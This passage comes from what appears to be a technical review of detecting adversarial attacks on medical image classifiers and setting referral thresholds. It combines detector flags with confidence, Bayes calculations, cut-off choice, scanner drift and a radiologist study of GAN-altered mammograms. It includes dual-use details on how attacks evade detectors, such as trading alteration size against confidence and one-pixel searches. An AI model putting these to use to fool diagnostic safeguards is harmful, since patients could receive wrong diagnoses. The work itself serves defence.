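| AG-Sononet-16 | CW | 88.6% | 98.2% | 19% |

A physician could use these numbers directly. About nine in ten diagnoses were in the upper group, and 98% to 99% of those were correct, whether or not someone had attacked the X-ray. The share of X-rays that are attacked matters a lot when interpreting a flagged diagnosis, but it would hardly matter for one in the upper group.

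The results are probably too good, though, because the attacks seem to have targeted the original classifier and not the vote. The clearest sign is in a second dataset, of skin images, where voting with ResNet-50 was right on 68.7% of clean images but 78.5% of those attacked with seven steps of PGD. An attack aimed at the vote should not improve its accuracy. Accuracy in the lower group is also strangely low, at 8% to 19%, when guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Counting abstentions as mistakes may explain some of this. Xu and colleagues also don't compare the RM with the classifier's ordinary confidence, which might have sorted the clean X-rays just as well.

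Even so, the table distinguishes detecting attacks from recognizing wrong diagnoses, which the other studies treat as one ability. Roughly the same share of clean and attacked X-rays had an RM of at least 1, so the RM would be almost useless for detecting these attacks. It was still very good at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, because the vote had already corrected most of the errors that the attacks caused. By contrast, the noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska caught most attacks on chest X-rays but passed nearly all of the clean X-rays that the classifier had misdiagnosed.

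## How the two signals depend on each other

The noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska was more reliable on chest X-rays that the classifier had diagnosed confidently. The simple Bayes calculation does not account for this, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by the same number for every flag, whatever the classifier's confidence. The size of the resulting error depends on how the two signals are related among clean images and among attacked ones.

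### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a detector flags 80% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones, and the classifier also has low confidence in 80% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones. The table shows two ways this could happen, each with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images.

| Signals present | Unrelated: attacked | Unrelated: clean | Overlapping: attacked | Overlapping: clean |
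|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and low confidence | 640 | 10 | 740 | 60 |
| Flag only | 160 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Low confidence only | 160 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 810 | 140 | 860 |

In the unrelated case, the signals are still correlated over all 2,000 images. Each occurs in 900 of them, so they would occur together about 405 times by chance, but they occur together 650 times. This correlation exists only because both signals respond to attacks. It doesn't invalidate the Bayes calculation, which requires only that the flag and the confidence be independent among clean images and among attacked images.

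The overlapping case breaks this requirement. Anyone who tested the signals separately would find the same rates as before and conclude that each multiplies the odds of an attack by 8, so both together multiply them by 64. That is correct in the unrelated case (640/10), but the true figure in the overlapping case is 740/60, or about 12. If 1% of images are attacked, an image with both signals would then appear to have a 39% chance of being attacked when the real chance is 11%.

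The same mistake makes images with neither signal look too safe. At an attack share of 10%, multiplying the separate ratios gives such an image a 0.5% chance of having been attacked, but the correct figure in the overlapping case is 1.8%.

An exact calculation takes the signals one after the other:

odds of attack = prior odds × (how common c is among attacked images / among clean images) × d(c) / f(c)

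Here d(c) and f(c) are the detector's detection rate and false alarm rate among images with confidence c. In the overlapping case, low confidence multiplies the odds that an image was attacked by 8. Among low-confidence images, the detector flags 92.5% of the attacked ones (740 of 800) and 60% of the clean ones (60 of 100), so a flag multiplies those odds by only about 1.5 more. Double counting would multiply them by 8 a second time instead of by 1.5.

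Dependence can also be useful when the two signals miss different images. If the detector missed 200 attacked images and the confidence missed a different 200, every attacked image would trigger at least one warning. Both signals miss 40 images in the unrelated case and 140 in the overlapping case.

### Confidence can rise or fall

Which of these patterns occurs depends partly on what an attack does to the confidence. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, tested softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, using only attacked images that the network misclassified. Against BIM, its AUC was 0.144, far worse than guessing, because the attacked images looked more certain than the clean ones. Against DeepFool it was 0.950, the best of the three scores they compared. The DeepFool images had an average confidence of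 54.0%, compared with 94.8% for correctly classified clean images. (They say that the 94.8% is for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but they seem to mean CIFAR-10.)

DeepFool stops at the class boundary, so it leaves the classifier with low confidence, while BIM can continue past the boundary and give the wrong class a high probability. BIM doesn't always make confidence misleading, though. On a small network for handwritten digits, confidence still had an AUC of 0.760 against BIM.

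Stronger attacks make the reversal more extreme. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, the AUC of confidence against PGD on ordinary photographs fell from 0.370 at an ε of 2/255 to 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. A rule that treated *high* confidence as suspicious would have had an AUC of 0.977 against the strongest attack. But the same rule would have had an AUC of 0.05 in the DeepFool test, so no fixed weight on confidence, positive or negative, suits both attacks. The rule would also cast doubt on the diagnoses that are most reliable when nobody is attacking.

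Aigrain and Detyniecki addressed this by training a small network on the logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which was lower in attacked images. On the handwritten digits, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for clean images, 10.8 for images attacked with BIM and 3.4 for those attacked with DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the new network raised the AUC against BIM from 0.144 to 0.979, but its AUC against DeepFool was only 0.890, lower than that of plain confidence. Its training set included examples of all these attacks, so a hospital should expect worse detection of an unfamiliar attack.

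An attacker can also choose the confidence directly. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes an attack on a CT image network in which a setting, κ, controls how far the wrong class must lead the true one. A larger κ gives higher confidence but requires a larger change to the image. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) describes attacks that strengthen the classifier's response to its two most likely classes while lowering the reported confidence, so low confidence does not prove that an attack was weak.

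Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) show the pattern on medical images in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*. They changed a single pixel in 64-by-64-pixel microscope images of breast tissue. The classifier gives the probability that an image shows mitosis, or cell division. They could see only this probability, and searched for the best pixel by trying 200 changes and repeatedly modifying the more successful ones. They used only images with a starting probability above 0.9 or below 0.1.

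| Aim of the attack | Images tried | Search got past its first round | Mean probability before | Mean after | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis to normal | 5,343 | 3,749 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Normal to mitosis | 80,725 | 205 | 0.048 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The probabilities are for the images in the fourth column only. Korpihalkola and colleagues call them confidence scores, but a probability of mitosis of 0.14 means "normal" with a confidence of 0.86. The typical image in the first row therefore went from a correct diagnosis at 0.96 to a wrong one at 0.86. In the second row, the typical image kept its correct diagnosis, but at a confidence of 0.69 instead of about 0.95. (The text says that 84% of these images crossed 0.5, which is impossible if the median was 0.31.)

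A hospital that referred every diagnosis with a confidence below 0.90 would refer the typical image in both rows. It would still accept 895 images, 24% of the first row, whose probability of mitosis ended below 0.05. These images were wrongly labelled normal with a confidence above 0.95.

### SafetyNet's trade-off

The detector and the classifier's probability can each catch attacks that the other misses if confident attacks are easy to detect and undetected attacks have low confidence. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) claim that both conditions hold in *SafetyNet*. Their detector reads one of the classifier's late layers, reduces each unit's activity to a coarse code, and compares the resulting pattern with those of known clean and attacked images. They report that attacks that push the wrong class to high confidence produce stranger patterns, while attacks such as DeepFool make small changes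 that are harder to detect but leave the confidence low.

They therefore added a second check, which rejects an image if its second-highest probability is too close to its highest. For CIFAR-10, it rejected an image if the second-highest was more than a quarter of the highest. They tested the check on attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. These attacks produced images with a mean confidence of 69% to 75%, compared with 95% for clean images. The check reduced the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection from 7–22% to 3–10%, but it also rejected 7% of clean images.

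The trade-off seems to be specific to the detector, not a general property of attacks. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an earlier detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. Two of the four attacks then produced images with mean confidences of 96% and 97%, as high as for clean images. For these attacks, the confidence check made almost no difference.

Even for SafetyNet, the evidence is weaker within a single attack. If the images that the detector misses have lower confidence, the confidence check should reject more of them than of the images the detector catches. The table gives the share of each group that the confidence check rejected, calculated from the published results. The calculation assumes that the published rejection rates count only misclassified images, because otherwise some of the numbers would be impossible. ImageNet is a collection of larger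 photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: missed by detector | CIFAR-10: caught | ImageNet: missed by detector | ImageNet: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (changes few pixels) | 50% | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| L2 (small total change) | 61% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Fast gradient sign | 50% | 44% | 36% | 56% |
| DeepFool | 62% | 64% | 95% | 96% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images that the detector missed were more often uncertain than those it caught for three of the four attacks. On ImageNet, this was not true for any attack, and for two attacks the missed images were clearly less often uncertain. The confidence check was still useful on ImageNet, especially against DeepFool, but mainly because it rejected many attacked images of every kind.

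Later work supports the trade-off across different attacks. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on two sets of photographs, ImageNet and Caltech-256. PGD, which made large alterations, produced high confidence and was easy to detect. Five detectors told its ImageNet images from clean ones with 96% to 99.7% accuracy. DDN, which makes very small alterations, left the confidence low, and the four older detectors were only 61% to 70% accurate against it.

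The PACA detector combines one network that examines the pixels with another that examines the gradient of the loss, which reflects the classifier's confidence. Together they were 91% accurate against the DDN attack and 96% against the CW attack. Without the pixel network, accuracy was still 91% against DDN but fell to 68% against CW. Without the gradient network, it fell to 76% against DDN but only to 92% against CW. The gradient network therefore helped more against DDN, and the pixel network more against CW. The EAD attack was harder for PACA to detect than the others because its alterations were small but the classifier's confidence was not very low. This suggests that an attack can partly evade both networks by balancing the size of its alterations against confidence.

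The trade-off also depends on what the detector measures. When *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* increased the attack strength ε from 2/255 to 8/255, the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector rose from 0.72 to 0.88, as Lu and colleagues would expect. The AUC of the stability score, which combines changes in the predicted class with changes in confidence under mild edits, fell from 0.83 to 0.73. Strongly attacked images were far from normal images in feature space, but their wrong predictions were also more stable. A hospital that used a stability test could therefore have the most trouble detecting the attacks that produce the most confident wrong predictions.

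### The confidence hidden in a gradient

Some detectors depend on confidence by construction. DAPHne is one of them, because its gradient size already contains the confidence. Suppose there are two diagnoses, and let z be the logit of the chosen one, so that the confidence c is the sigmoid of z. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log c if the chosen diagnosis is treated as correct. Its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − c). By the chain rule,

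gradient of the loss = −(1 − c) × gradient of z

where both gradients are taken over the pixels. If h is the size of the gradient of z, the size of the loss gradient is (1 − c) × h.

With several diagnoses, the loss gradient is a sum over the alternatives. Each one contributes its probability times the gradient of the gap between the chosen logit and its own. These probabilities add up to 1 − c, so

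size of the loss gradient ≤ (1 − c) × H

where H is the size of the steepest of those gaps' gradients. This is a bound and not an equation because the contributions can partly cancel.

The factor 1 − c is 0.4 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.03 at 0.97 and 0.001 at 0.999. An image at 0.999 would need a logit 30 times as sensitive to the pixels to have as large a loss gradient as an image at 0.97. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any dataset.

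DAPHne's score is a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − c), where g is the rescaled gradient size. If the loss is cross-entropy, there are two diagnoses and the rescaling simply divides by a constant m, the score becomes

S = (1 − c) × (a × h / m + 1 − a)

The weighted sum is therefore really a product of the doubt and a penalty, like SIRC, and it has the same weakness. As the confidence approaches 1, both terms shrink together. With equal weights, an attacked image with a confidence of 0.9999 would score only about 0.001, compared with 0.065 for the clean image at 0.97 in the earlier example, even if its logit were six times as sensitive. (A rescaling that also subtracted a constant would shift these scores but not stop them from shrinking.)

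The second term still has some use, since h differs from image to image and DAPHne's combined score detected more attacks than either part alone. But a hospital has to be careful about using the classifier's confidence again afterwards. DAPHne can flag a clean image mainly because the classifier is unsure. If a grid then assigns "do not use" because the image is both flagged and uncertain, it counts the same uncertainty twice.

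*Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) illustrates this by comparing two versions of BIM, one that stops when the classification changes and one that continues for a fixed number of steps. It uses gradients over the network's weights instead of the pixels, but the factor 1 − c is the same. On photographs from two classes, the gradient was larger than for the clean original in 93% of images from the version that stopped, but in only 2% from the version that continued. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, where the figures were 98% and 64%.

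One remedy is to use the direction of the gradient instead of its size, since multiplying by 1 − c changes only the size. Dhaliwal and Shintre compare the direction for a new image with the directions for training images. On both kinds of image, a detector based on this comparison had an AUC of at least 0.99 against the version of BIM that continued, though its training data included such attacks.

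*GraN* (2020) instead takes the predicted class from the original image but computes the loss on a smoothed copy. The factor is then one minus the probability that this class receives after smoothing. If smoothing undoes part of an attack, this probability drops and the gradient becomes large, even if the confidence on the original image was close to 1. Another option is to use h itself, which removes the factor entirely, but what remains may not detect attacks well.

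### Measuring the dependence

The simplest measurement is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the images when sorted by confidence with their order when sorted by detector score. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. It uses every image, so it needs fewer images than a table of flags. If the two signals were unrelated, the correlation in a sample of 200 images would usually fall between about −0.14 and 0.14. The correlation has to be calculated separately for clean and attacked images, because mixing them brings back the harmless correlation from the first example.

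Combining images from different attacks can mislead in the same way. A set of DeepFool and PGD images would show a link between low confidence and difficult detection even if neither attack's images showed one alone. That link is real for a hospital that faces both attacks in those proportions, but it would change with the proportions, which nobody knows. Reporting the correlation separately for each attack is safer.

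*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measures label stability as the share of six mild edits that leave a prediction unchanged. On clean images, it reports rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.68 between label stability and the gap between the top two logits. With confidence held fixed, the correlation averaged only 0.07, but this figure is less informative than it looks because the logit gap and confidence are almost the same quantity.

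The first correlation arises because an edit can change the prediction only if it moves the logits far enough to close the lead, which requires the lead to be at most √2 times the size of the movement. Counting changed predictions is therefore another way to measure confidence. The size of the movement had almost no correlation with the lead (−0.02 for convolutional networks, the older of the two designs tested). The same edits can thus give a signal that repeats the confidence or one that is nearly independent of it, depending on whether the detector records changed predictions or the size of the movement. Independence alone isn't enough, however, because the size of the movement was almost useless for finding errors on clean images.

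A second method is to calculate the detection rate, d(c), and the false alarm rate, f(c), directly in each confidence band. The chest X-ray results of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska imply that a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by about 54 when the classifier originally gave the true diagnosis a probability above 0.8, and by about 11 when that probability was between 0.5 and 0.8. If 1% of X-rays were attacked, a flagged X-ray would have a 35% chance of being attacked in the higher band and a 10% chance in the lower one. A hospital could use these multipliers only if they still held when the attacked X-rays were sorted by the classifier's confidence after the attack.

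Comparing predictions within a confidence band can also show that a signal only seems to add information. Among clean predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability detected errors with an AUC of 0.508, no better than guessing, while the lead of the top logit reached 0.773. These AUCs are averages over many runs. A single run would be unreliable because each had only about 15 errors among some 600 such predictions.

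The most practical way to measure the dependence is to test how much the second signal improves a model that already uses the first. This involves fitting one logistic regression to the confidence alone and another to both signals, then comparing them on images used to fit neither. On clean images, adding label stability to a model based on confidence and the top logit's lead over the second raised the AUC for predicting errors by 0.001.

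The gain can be much larger when something has misled the classifier. On ordinary photographs with added random noise, the second signal raised the AUC by 0.13 when the model had trained on labelled examples of the same noise. The gain fell to 0.067 after training on other types of noise, 0.009 after training only on clean images, and 0.002 after training on other kinds of damage, such as blur. A hospital could therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of combining the signals if the same attack appears in both its training and test images.

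On a mixture of clean photographs and photographs attacked with PGD at an ε of 2/255, the stability score separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* gives no figure for the two combined on that mixture, and it tested attacks only on ordinary photographs. A medical version of the experiment would attack the kind of images a hospital uses, record the confidence and detector score after each attack, and test the combined model on an attack left out of its training.

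## Setting the thresholds and the levels

A system that uses both a flag and a confidence needs at least two cut-offs, one for the detector score and one for the confidence. A hospital can set them by counting false alarms on clean images, by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores, by using an algorithm to sort the images into groups, or by weighing the harm of mistakes against the burden of referrals. These methods give different cut-offs because each controls a different quantity.

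### Cut-offs from clean images

The percentile rule needs only a collection of clean images. The hospital runs the detector on all of them, sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that a chosen share, say 2%, lies above it. Babuc's DAPHne works this way. The rule fixes only the false alarm rate, not the share of attacks detected. A detector with random scores would flag 2% of clean images and only 2% of attacked ones.

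Even the false alarm rate can change a little on new images. In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018), a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean photographs flagged 6% of those in the test set. Thresholds need more care when a detector combines several tests. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) describes a non-medical detector that flags an image if any of three tests fires, with thresholds that reject at most 10% of clean inputs. If that limit applied to each test separately and the tests were independent, together they would reject up to 27% of clean images (1 − 0.9³).

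Another common rule puts the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations, usually two, from the average clean score, as in the noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 2.3% of clean images score more than two standard deviations above the average. *DAFAR* (2021) assumes a normal distribution after finding that its scores look roughly normal. Its threshold is the upper end of the range that should contain the scores of 95% of clean photographs, or 99.7% of clean handwritten digits. Half of the remaining scores should fall below the range, so the intended false alarm rates are 2.5% for photographs and 0.15% for digits.

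Detector scores often have a long tail, with most clean images scoring close to zero and a few far higher. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, 5.0% of images score more than two standard deviations above the average, over twice as many as in a bell curve. Without any assumption about the shape, the share is only guaranteed to be at most 20%. Setting the threshold at two standard deviations above the average does require fewer images than using a high percentile, because the standard deviation uses every score. But a hospital with enough images can count how many exceed the threshold.

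Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska add that choosing the threshold by hand for a particular network can improve detection further. To do this, a hospital would need attacked images to test on, and the threshold might not suit a different attack.

### How many clean images it takes

Suppose a hospital uses 607 clean images, about as many as in Babuc's test set of cells, to set a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate. Only 12 of those images lie above the threshold. Another 607 images from the same source could easily have included seven or 20 above it, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.4%. At those rates, a department that processes 200 images a day would get between two and seven false alarms a day.

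| Clean images | Images above the threshold | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 607 | 12 | 1.0% to 3.4% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% to 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. The table assumes that the images are independent. Four views of the same patient tend to get similar scores, so the hospital learns less about the false alarm rate from them than from images of four different patients.

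### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoid choosing a threshold at all. They give each image a trust score that combines two measures of how easily an attack could change its classification. To get the first, they attack the image and measure how far the attack has to move it before the classification changes. For the other, they remove fine detail from the image step by step until the classification changes, and an image that needs its fine detail gets a lower value. They rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean:

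T = 2 × d × F / (d + F)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a high value on one measure can't make up for a low value on the other. An image with d = 0.8 and F = 0.2 gets a T of 0.32, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

The K-means algorithm then divides the images into two clusters. It looks for the two centres that minimise the total squared distance between the images and their nearest centre. The system gives a diagnosis for images in the cluster with high trust scores and refers the rest to a person.

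K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not there are two kinds of image. If the trust scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means would split them at 0.5 and refer half of the images, even if every diagnosis was correct. The method therefore doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate or error rate.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had misclassified only 12% to 36% of the images in the low-trust cluster, depending on the network and on the attack used to measure d. The trust score still did better than d alone, which gave 9% to 33%. The highest figures came from a network trained on attacked images, which already made many mistakes (in its worst class, it classified only 48% of clean images correctly). With an ordinary network of the same design, 86% to 88% of the referred images had been classified correctly. Nayak and colleagues also write that their method flags nearly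 77% of incorrect predictions, but their table reports a different quantity.

Whether it is worth referring 100 cases to catch 12 mistakes depends on the price of a referral and the price of a mistake.

### Weighing mistakes against referrals

The standard way to compare the two prices is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it in a general form. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the true diagnosis for image x is y, and let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of answering a when the truth is y. The expected cost of answering a is

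Σ p(y | x) × ℓ(y, a), summed over all possible diagnoses y

The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, r(x), and gives it if r(x) is below ε, the loss assigned to a referral. If r(x) is above ε, the system refers the case. Like the plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, this chooses the action with the lowest expected loss for each image.

If a correct diagnosis costs nothing and every mistake costs the same amount L, the expected cost of answering is (1 − P(correct)) × L. The system should then refer a case if

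P(correct) < 1 − ε / L

If a second reading costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, the cut-off is 0.95.

In cancer screening, the two possible mistakes are far from equal. Suppose that a second reading costs 1 unit, recalling a healthy woman for more tests costs 10 and missing a cancer costs 200. (These numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example.) If the probability of cancer is p, the expected costs are:

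- 200 × p for answering "no cancer".
- 10 × (1 − p) for answering "cancer".
- 1 for a referral.

Reporting "no cancer" has a lower expected loss than a referral only if p is below 0.005, and reporting "cancer" does only if p is above 0.90. The system should therefore refer everything in between. It needs a confidence of at least 0.995 to report "no cancer" but only 0.90 to report "cancer", so a single cut-off for both answers would be wrong for at least one of them.

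This calculation assumes that the second reading is always right. If the second reader missed 10% of cancers, a referral would cost 1 + 20 × p. The lower cut-off would rise only from 0.005 to 0.0056, but the upper one would fall from 0.90 to 0.30. Above 0.30, the expected harm from the second reader dismissing a cancer outweighs the expected harm from recalling a healthy woman.

The flag affects the decision by changing p. This example uses the original costs and the noise test's detection and false alarm rates, and assumes that every attacked diagnosis is wrong. Even if the classifier were certain, the system could report a flagged "no cancer" only if attackers had altered fewer than about 1 in 6,300 images. For a flagged "cancer", the limit is about 1 in 285. A hospital with these costs should therefore send almost every flagged "no cancer" to a radiologist, but it might let some flagged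 "cancer" results stand.

### Fixing the error rate or the workload

Many hospitals would struggle to put a number on the harm of a missed cancer. Franc and colleagues note that the losses being compared can even be in different units, such as a patient's lost years and a radiologist's minutes. In that case, a hospital can set a maximum error rate for the diagnoses the system gives and have it answer as many cases as possible within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases answered, to match the staff available for second readings, and set the system to make as few errors as possible.

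Franc and colleagues prove that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule, which refers a case if its expected loss is above a cut-off, and that only the value of the cut-off differs between the goals.

When a hospital sets a maximum error rate, the cut-off for each diagnosis's chance of being wrong is usually higher than that rate. Suppose that 900 diagnoses each have a 1% chance of being wrong and another 100 each have an 11% chance. Accepting all 1,000 would produce about 20 errors, or 2%, so a hospital with a 2% target would accept all of them. It would meet its target, but 100 patients would each receive a diagnosis with an 11% chance of being wrong.

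A grid makes it harder to match a target error rate exactly. With four cells there are only four levels of risk, so accepting one more cell may take the error rate from well below the target to well above it. The optimal rule then accepts a random share of the cases in that cell, but a hospital would find it hard to explain to a patient why chance decided whether a radiologist looked at her scan.

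*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) shows how much the error rate in cervical screening can fall as the system answers fewer cases. Albzour and Lam trained two networks to classify 917 images of single cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with an ensemble of both. Each image was used for testing once across five training runs, and the system answered the cases with the highest confidence first.

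| | Better single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Errors when it answers everything | 31 (3.4%) | 25 (2.7%) |
| Abnormal cells called normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |

The two had nearly the same accuracy, but the ensemble could answer about four times as many cases before making a mistake. Its errors were mostly among its least confident predictions, where referral would catch them.

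The share answered before the first error is a fragile measure because it depends on a single image. One confident mistake at about the 168th place limited the single network to 18.3%. The ensemble made no errors in its first 668 answers, but its true error rate could still be up to about 0.4%, and perhaps more, because the stopping point depended on where the first error occurred. The average error rate over all possible shares answered is a steadier measure. It was 0.22% for the ensemble and 0.45% for the single network, and the ensemble had the lower value in all five runs.

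Weighting mistakes by the harm they do could reverse the ranking. If the systems answer every case, the ensemble misses four more abnormal cells than the single network and raises ten fewer false alarms. The single network is therefore the better choice if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it surely is in cancer screening. Albzour and Lam acknowledge that their measure weights both mistakes equally. They also point out that abnormal cells outnumber normal ones by almost three to one in their data, whereas most women in a screening programme have normal results.

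The ensemble had the worse calibration. This would matter to a hospital that applies Chow's rule and accepts every diagnosis with a confidence above 0.995, but not to one that accepts the most confident 70% of diagnoses.

### Adding up the referrals

Suppose that a hospital has set both cut-offs separately, so that the detector flags 3% of clean images and 5% of clean images have low confidence. If it refers a case for either reason, the total lies between two limits. If every flagged image also has low confidence, the hospital refers 5%. If no image has both problems, it refers 8%. If the two are independent, the share is

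1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 7.85%

A department with 200 images a day would therefore refer between 10 and 16 of them, or 15.7 on average if the signals are independent. The number should be closer to 10 for a detector whose score includes the confidence, as DAPHne's does.

If the signals are independent, the number of referrals should vary around the average, from 8 to 23 on most days. If the department's radiologists have time for 20 a day, they would fall behind on about one day in ten, even without any attacks.

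A department that can refer only 5% of cases in total has to tighten at least one cut-off. It could, for instance, allow 2% to be flagged and 3.1% to have low confidence. To divide the total, Chow's rule suggests comparing the last case that each cut-off refers. If the flagged case has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis and the low-confidence case has a 70% chance, and mistakes in both would do equal harm, the department should refer fewer flagged images and more uncertain ones.

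### New scanners and new patients

Having many clean images does not help to set a threshold if they come from a different kind of machine from the one in use. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three kinds of device. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer, and the best single cut-off was 23.

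| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Share flagged at a cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers found in screening that fell below 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Best cut-off for the device | 37 | 30 | 16 |

With a separate cut-off for each device, the program flagged 12.7% of all mammograms instead of 18.6% and found two more of the cancers that radiologists had detected. Eight of the 33 such cancers on the Philips device still fell below its cut-off. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the AI on some devices. Their results for the device cut-offs are probably slightly optimistic, because they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms.

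They chose each cut-off by maximising the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged). This implicitly gives missed cancers and false alarms different weights. Only 130 of the women had cancer, so missing one cancer lowers the sum as much as about 173 false alarms. Applied to an attack detector at an attack share of 0.1%, the same method would count one missed attack as much as 999 false alarms.

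These scores measure suspicion of cancer, not tampering. A cut-off for an attack detector could depend even more on the scanner, because the detector picks up slight disturbances, and image noise varies between scanners.

A cut-off can also go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system at two British screening services in 2023, with cut-offs based on data from 2016. The system recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the cut-offs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUC for cancer of 0.98 on both the old and the new data, so a hospital that monitored only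 the AUC would have missed the problem.

In the older data, Kelly and colleagues also found that the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. It also tended to recall Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too often, though mostly at cut-offs outside the range the researchers used.

A hospital may need one score to detect when a cut-off no longer fits, such as after a change of scanner, and a different one to choose cases for referral. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on fetal ultrasound. The main network, which recognises which part of the fetus an image shows, was less accurate on images from another site and less accurate still on images from simpler scanners in Africa. The uncertainty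 of a second network, trained to recognise the model of scanner, was the best signal that an image came from an unfamiliar source. But the main network's own uncertainty was generally better for deciding which answers to withhold.

### Four levels and what to do about them

A separate confidence level is worth having only if it leads to a different action. The detector's flag and a single cut-off for the classifier's confidence give four regions, and each can have its own action. The last column gives the expected number of clean images in each region per day for a department that handles 200 images a day, assuming 3% false alarms, 5% low confidence and independent signals.

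| Level | Flag | Confidence | Action | Clean images a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | no | above the cut-off | Report the diagnosis. | 184 |
| Low | no | below the cut-off | A radiologist reads the image and treats the classifier's diagnosis as a suggestion. | 10 |
| Check | yes | above the cut-off | Staff hold back the diagnosis and compare the file with the original on the scanner. | 6 |
| Do not use | yes | below the cut-off | Staff discard the diagnosis, a radiologist reads the original, and security staff trace the file. | 0.3 |

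The cut-off can depend on the diagnosis. With the costs in the screening example, it would be 0.995 for "no cancer" and 0.90 for "cancer".

"Check" is meant to be temporary. If the file matches the scanner's stored copy, the flag was probably a false alarm, and the diagnosis can move up to "high". If the file doesn't match, the diagnosis moves down to "do not use", however confident the classifier was. A match can't rule out an attack before the scanner stored its copy.

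A hospital that can't retrieve original images quickly has no separate action for "check", so it should merge the two flagged levels, leaving three levels in total. Any hospital should also merge them during a known attack, because a flagged diagnosis is then much less likely to be correct.

### What a radiologist can see

Sending flagged images to a radiologist helps only if the radiologist can either recognise the tampering or make the right diagnosis despite it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether radiologists could recognise it. They trained GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. Unlike the slight alterations of FGSM or PGD, these changes affect what the image appears to show. The altered images fooled a diagnostic network in 69.1% of the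 cases it had originally classified correctly.

Five breast radiologists then looked at mammograms and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They began with 100 mammograms they knew were real, then looked at 100 more without being told that these were also real. They next looked at 436 images, half of them altered. For training, they saw 100 real mammograms side by side with the altered versions and an image of the differences. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

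| Experience | Altered images recognised, before training | After training | Real images recognised, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

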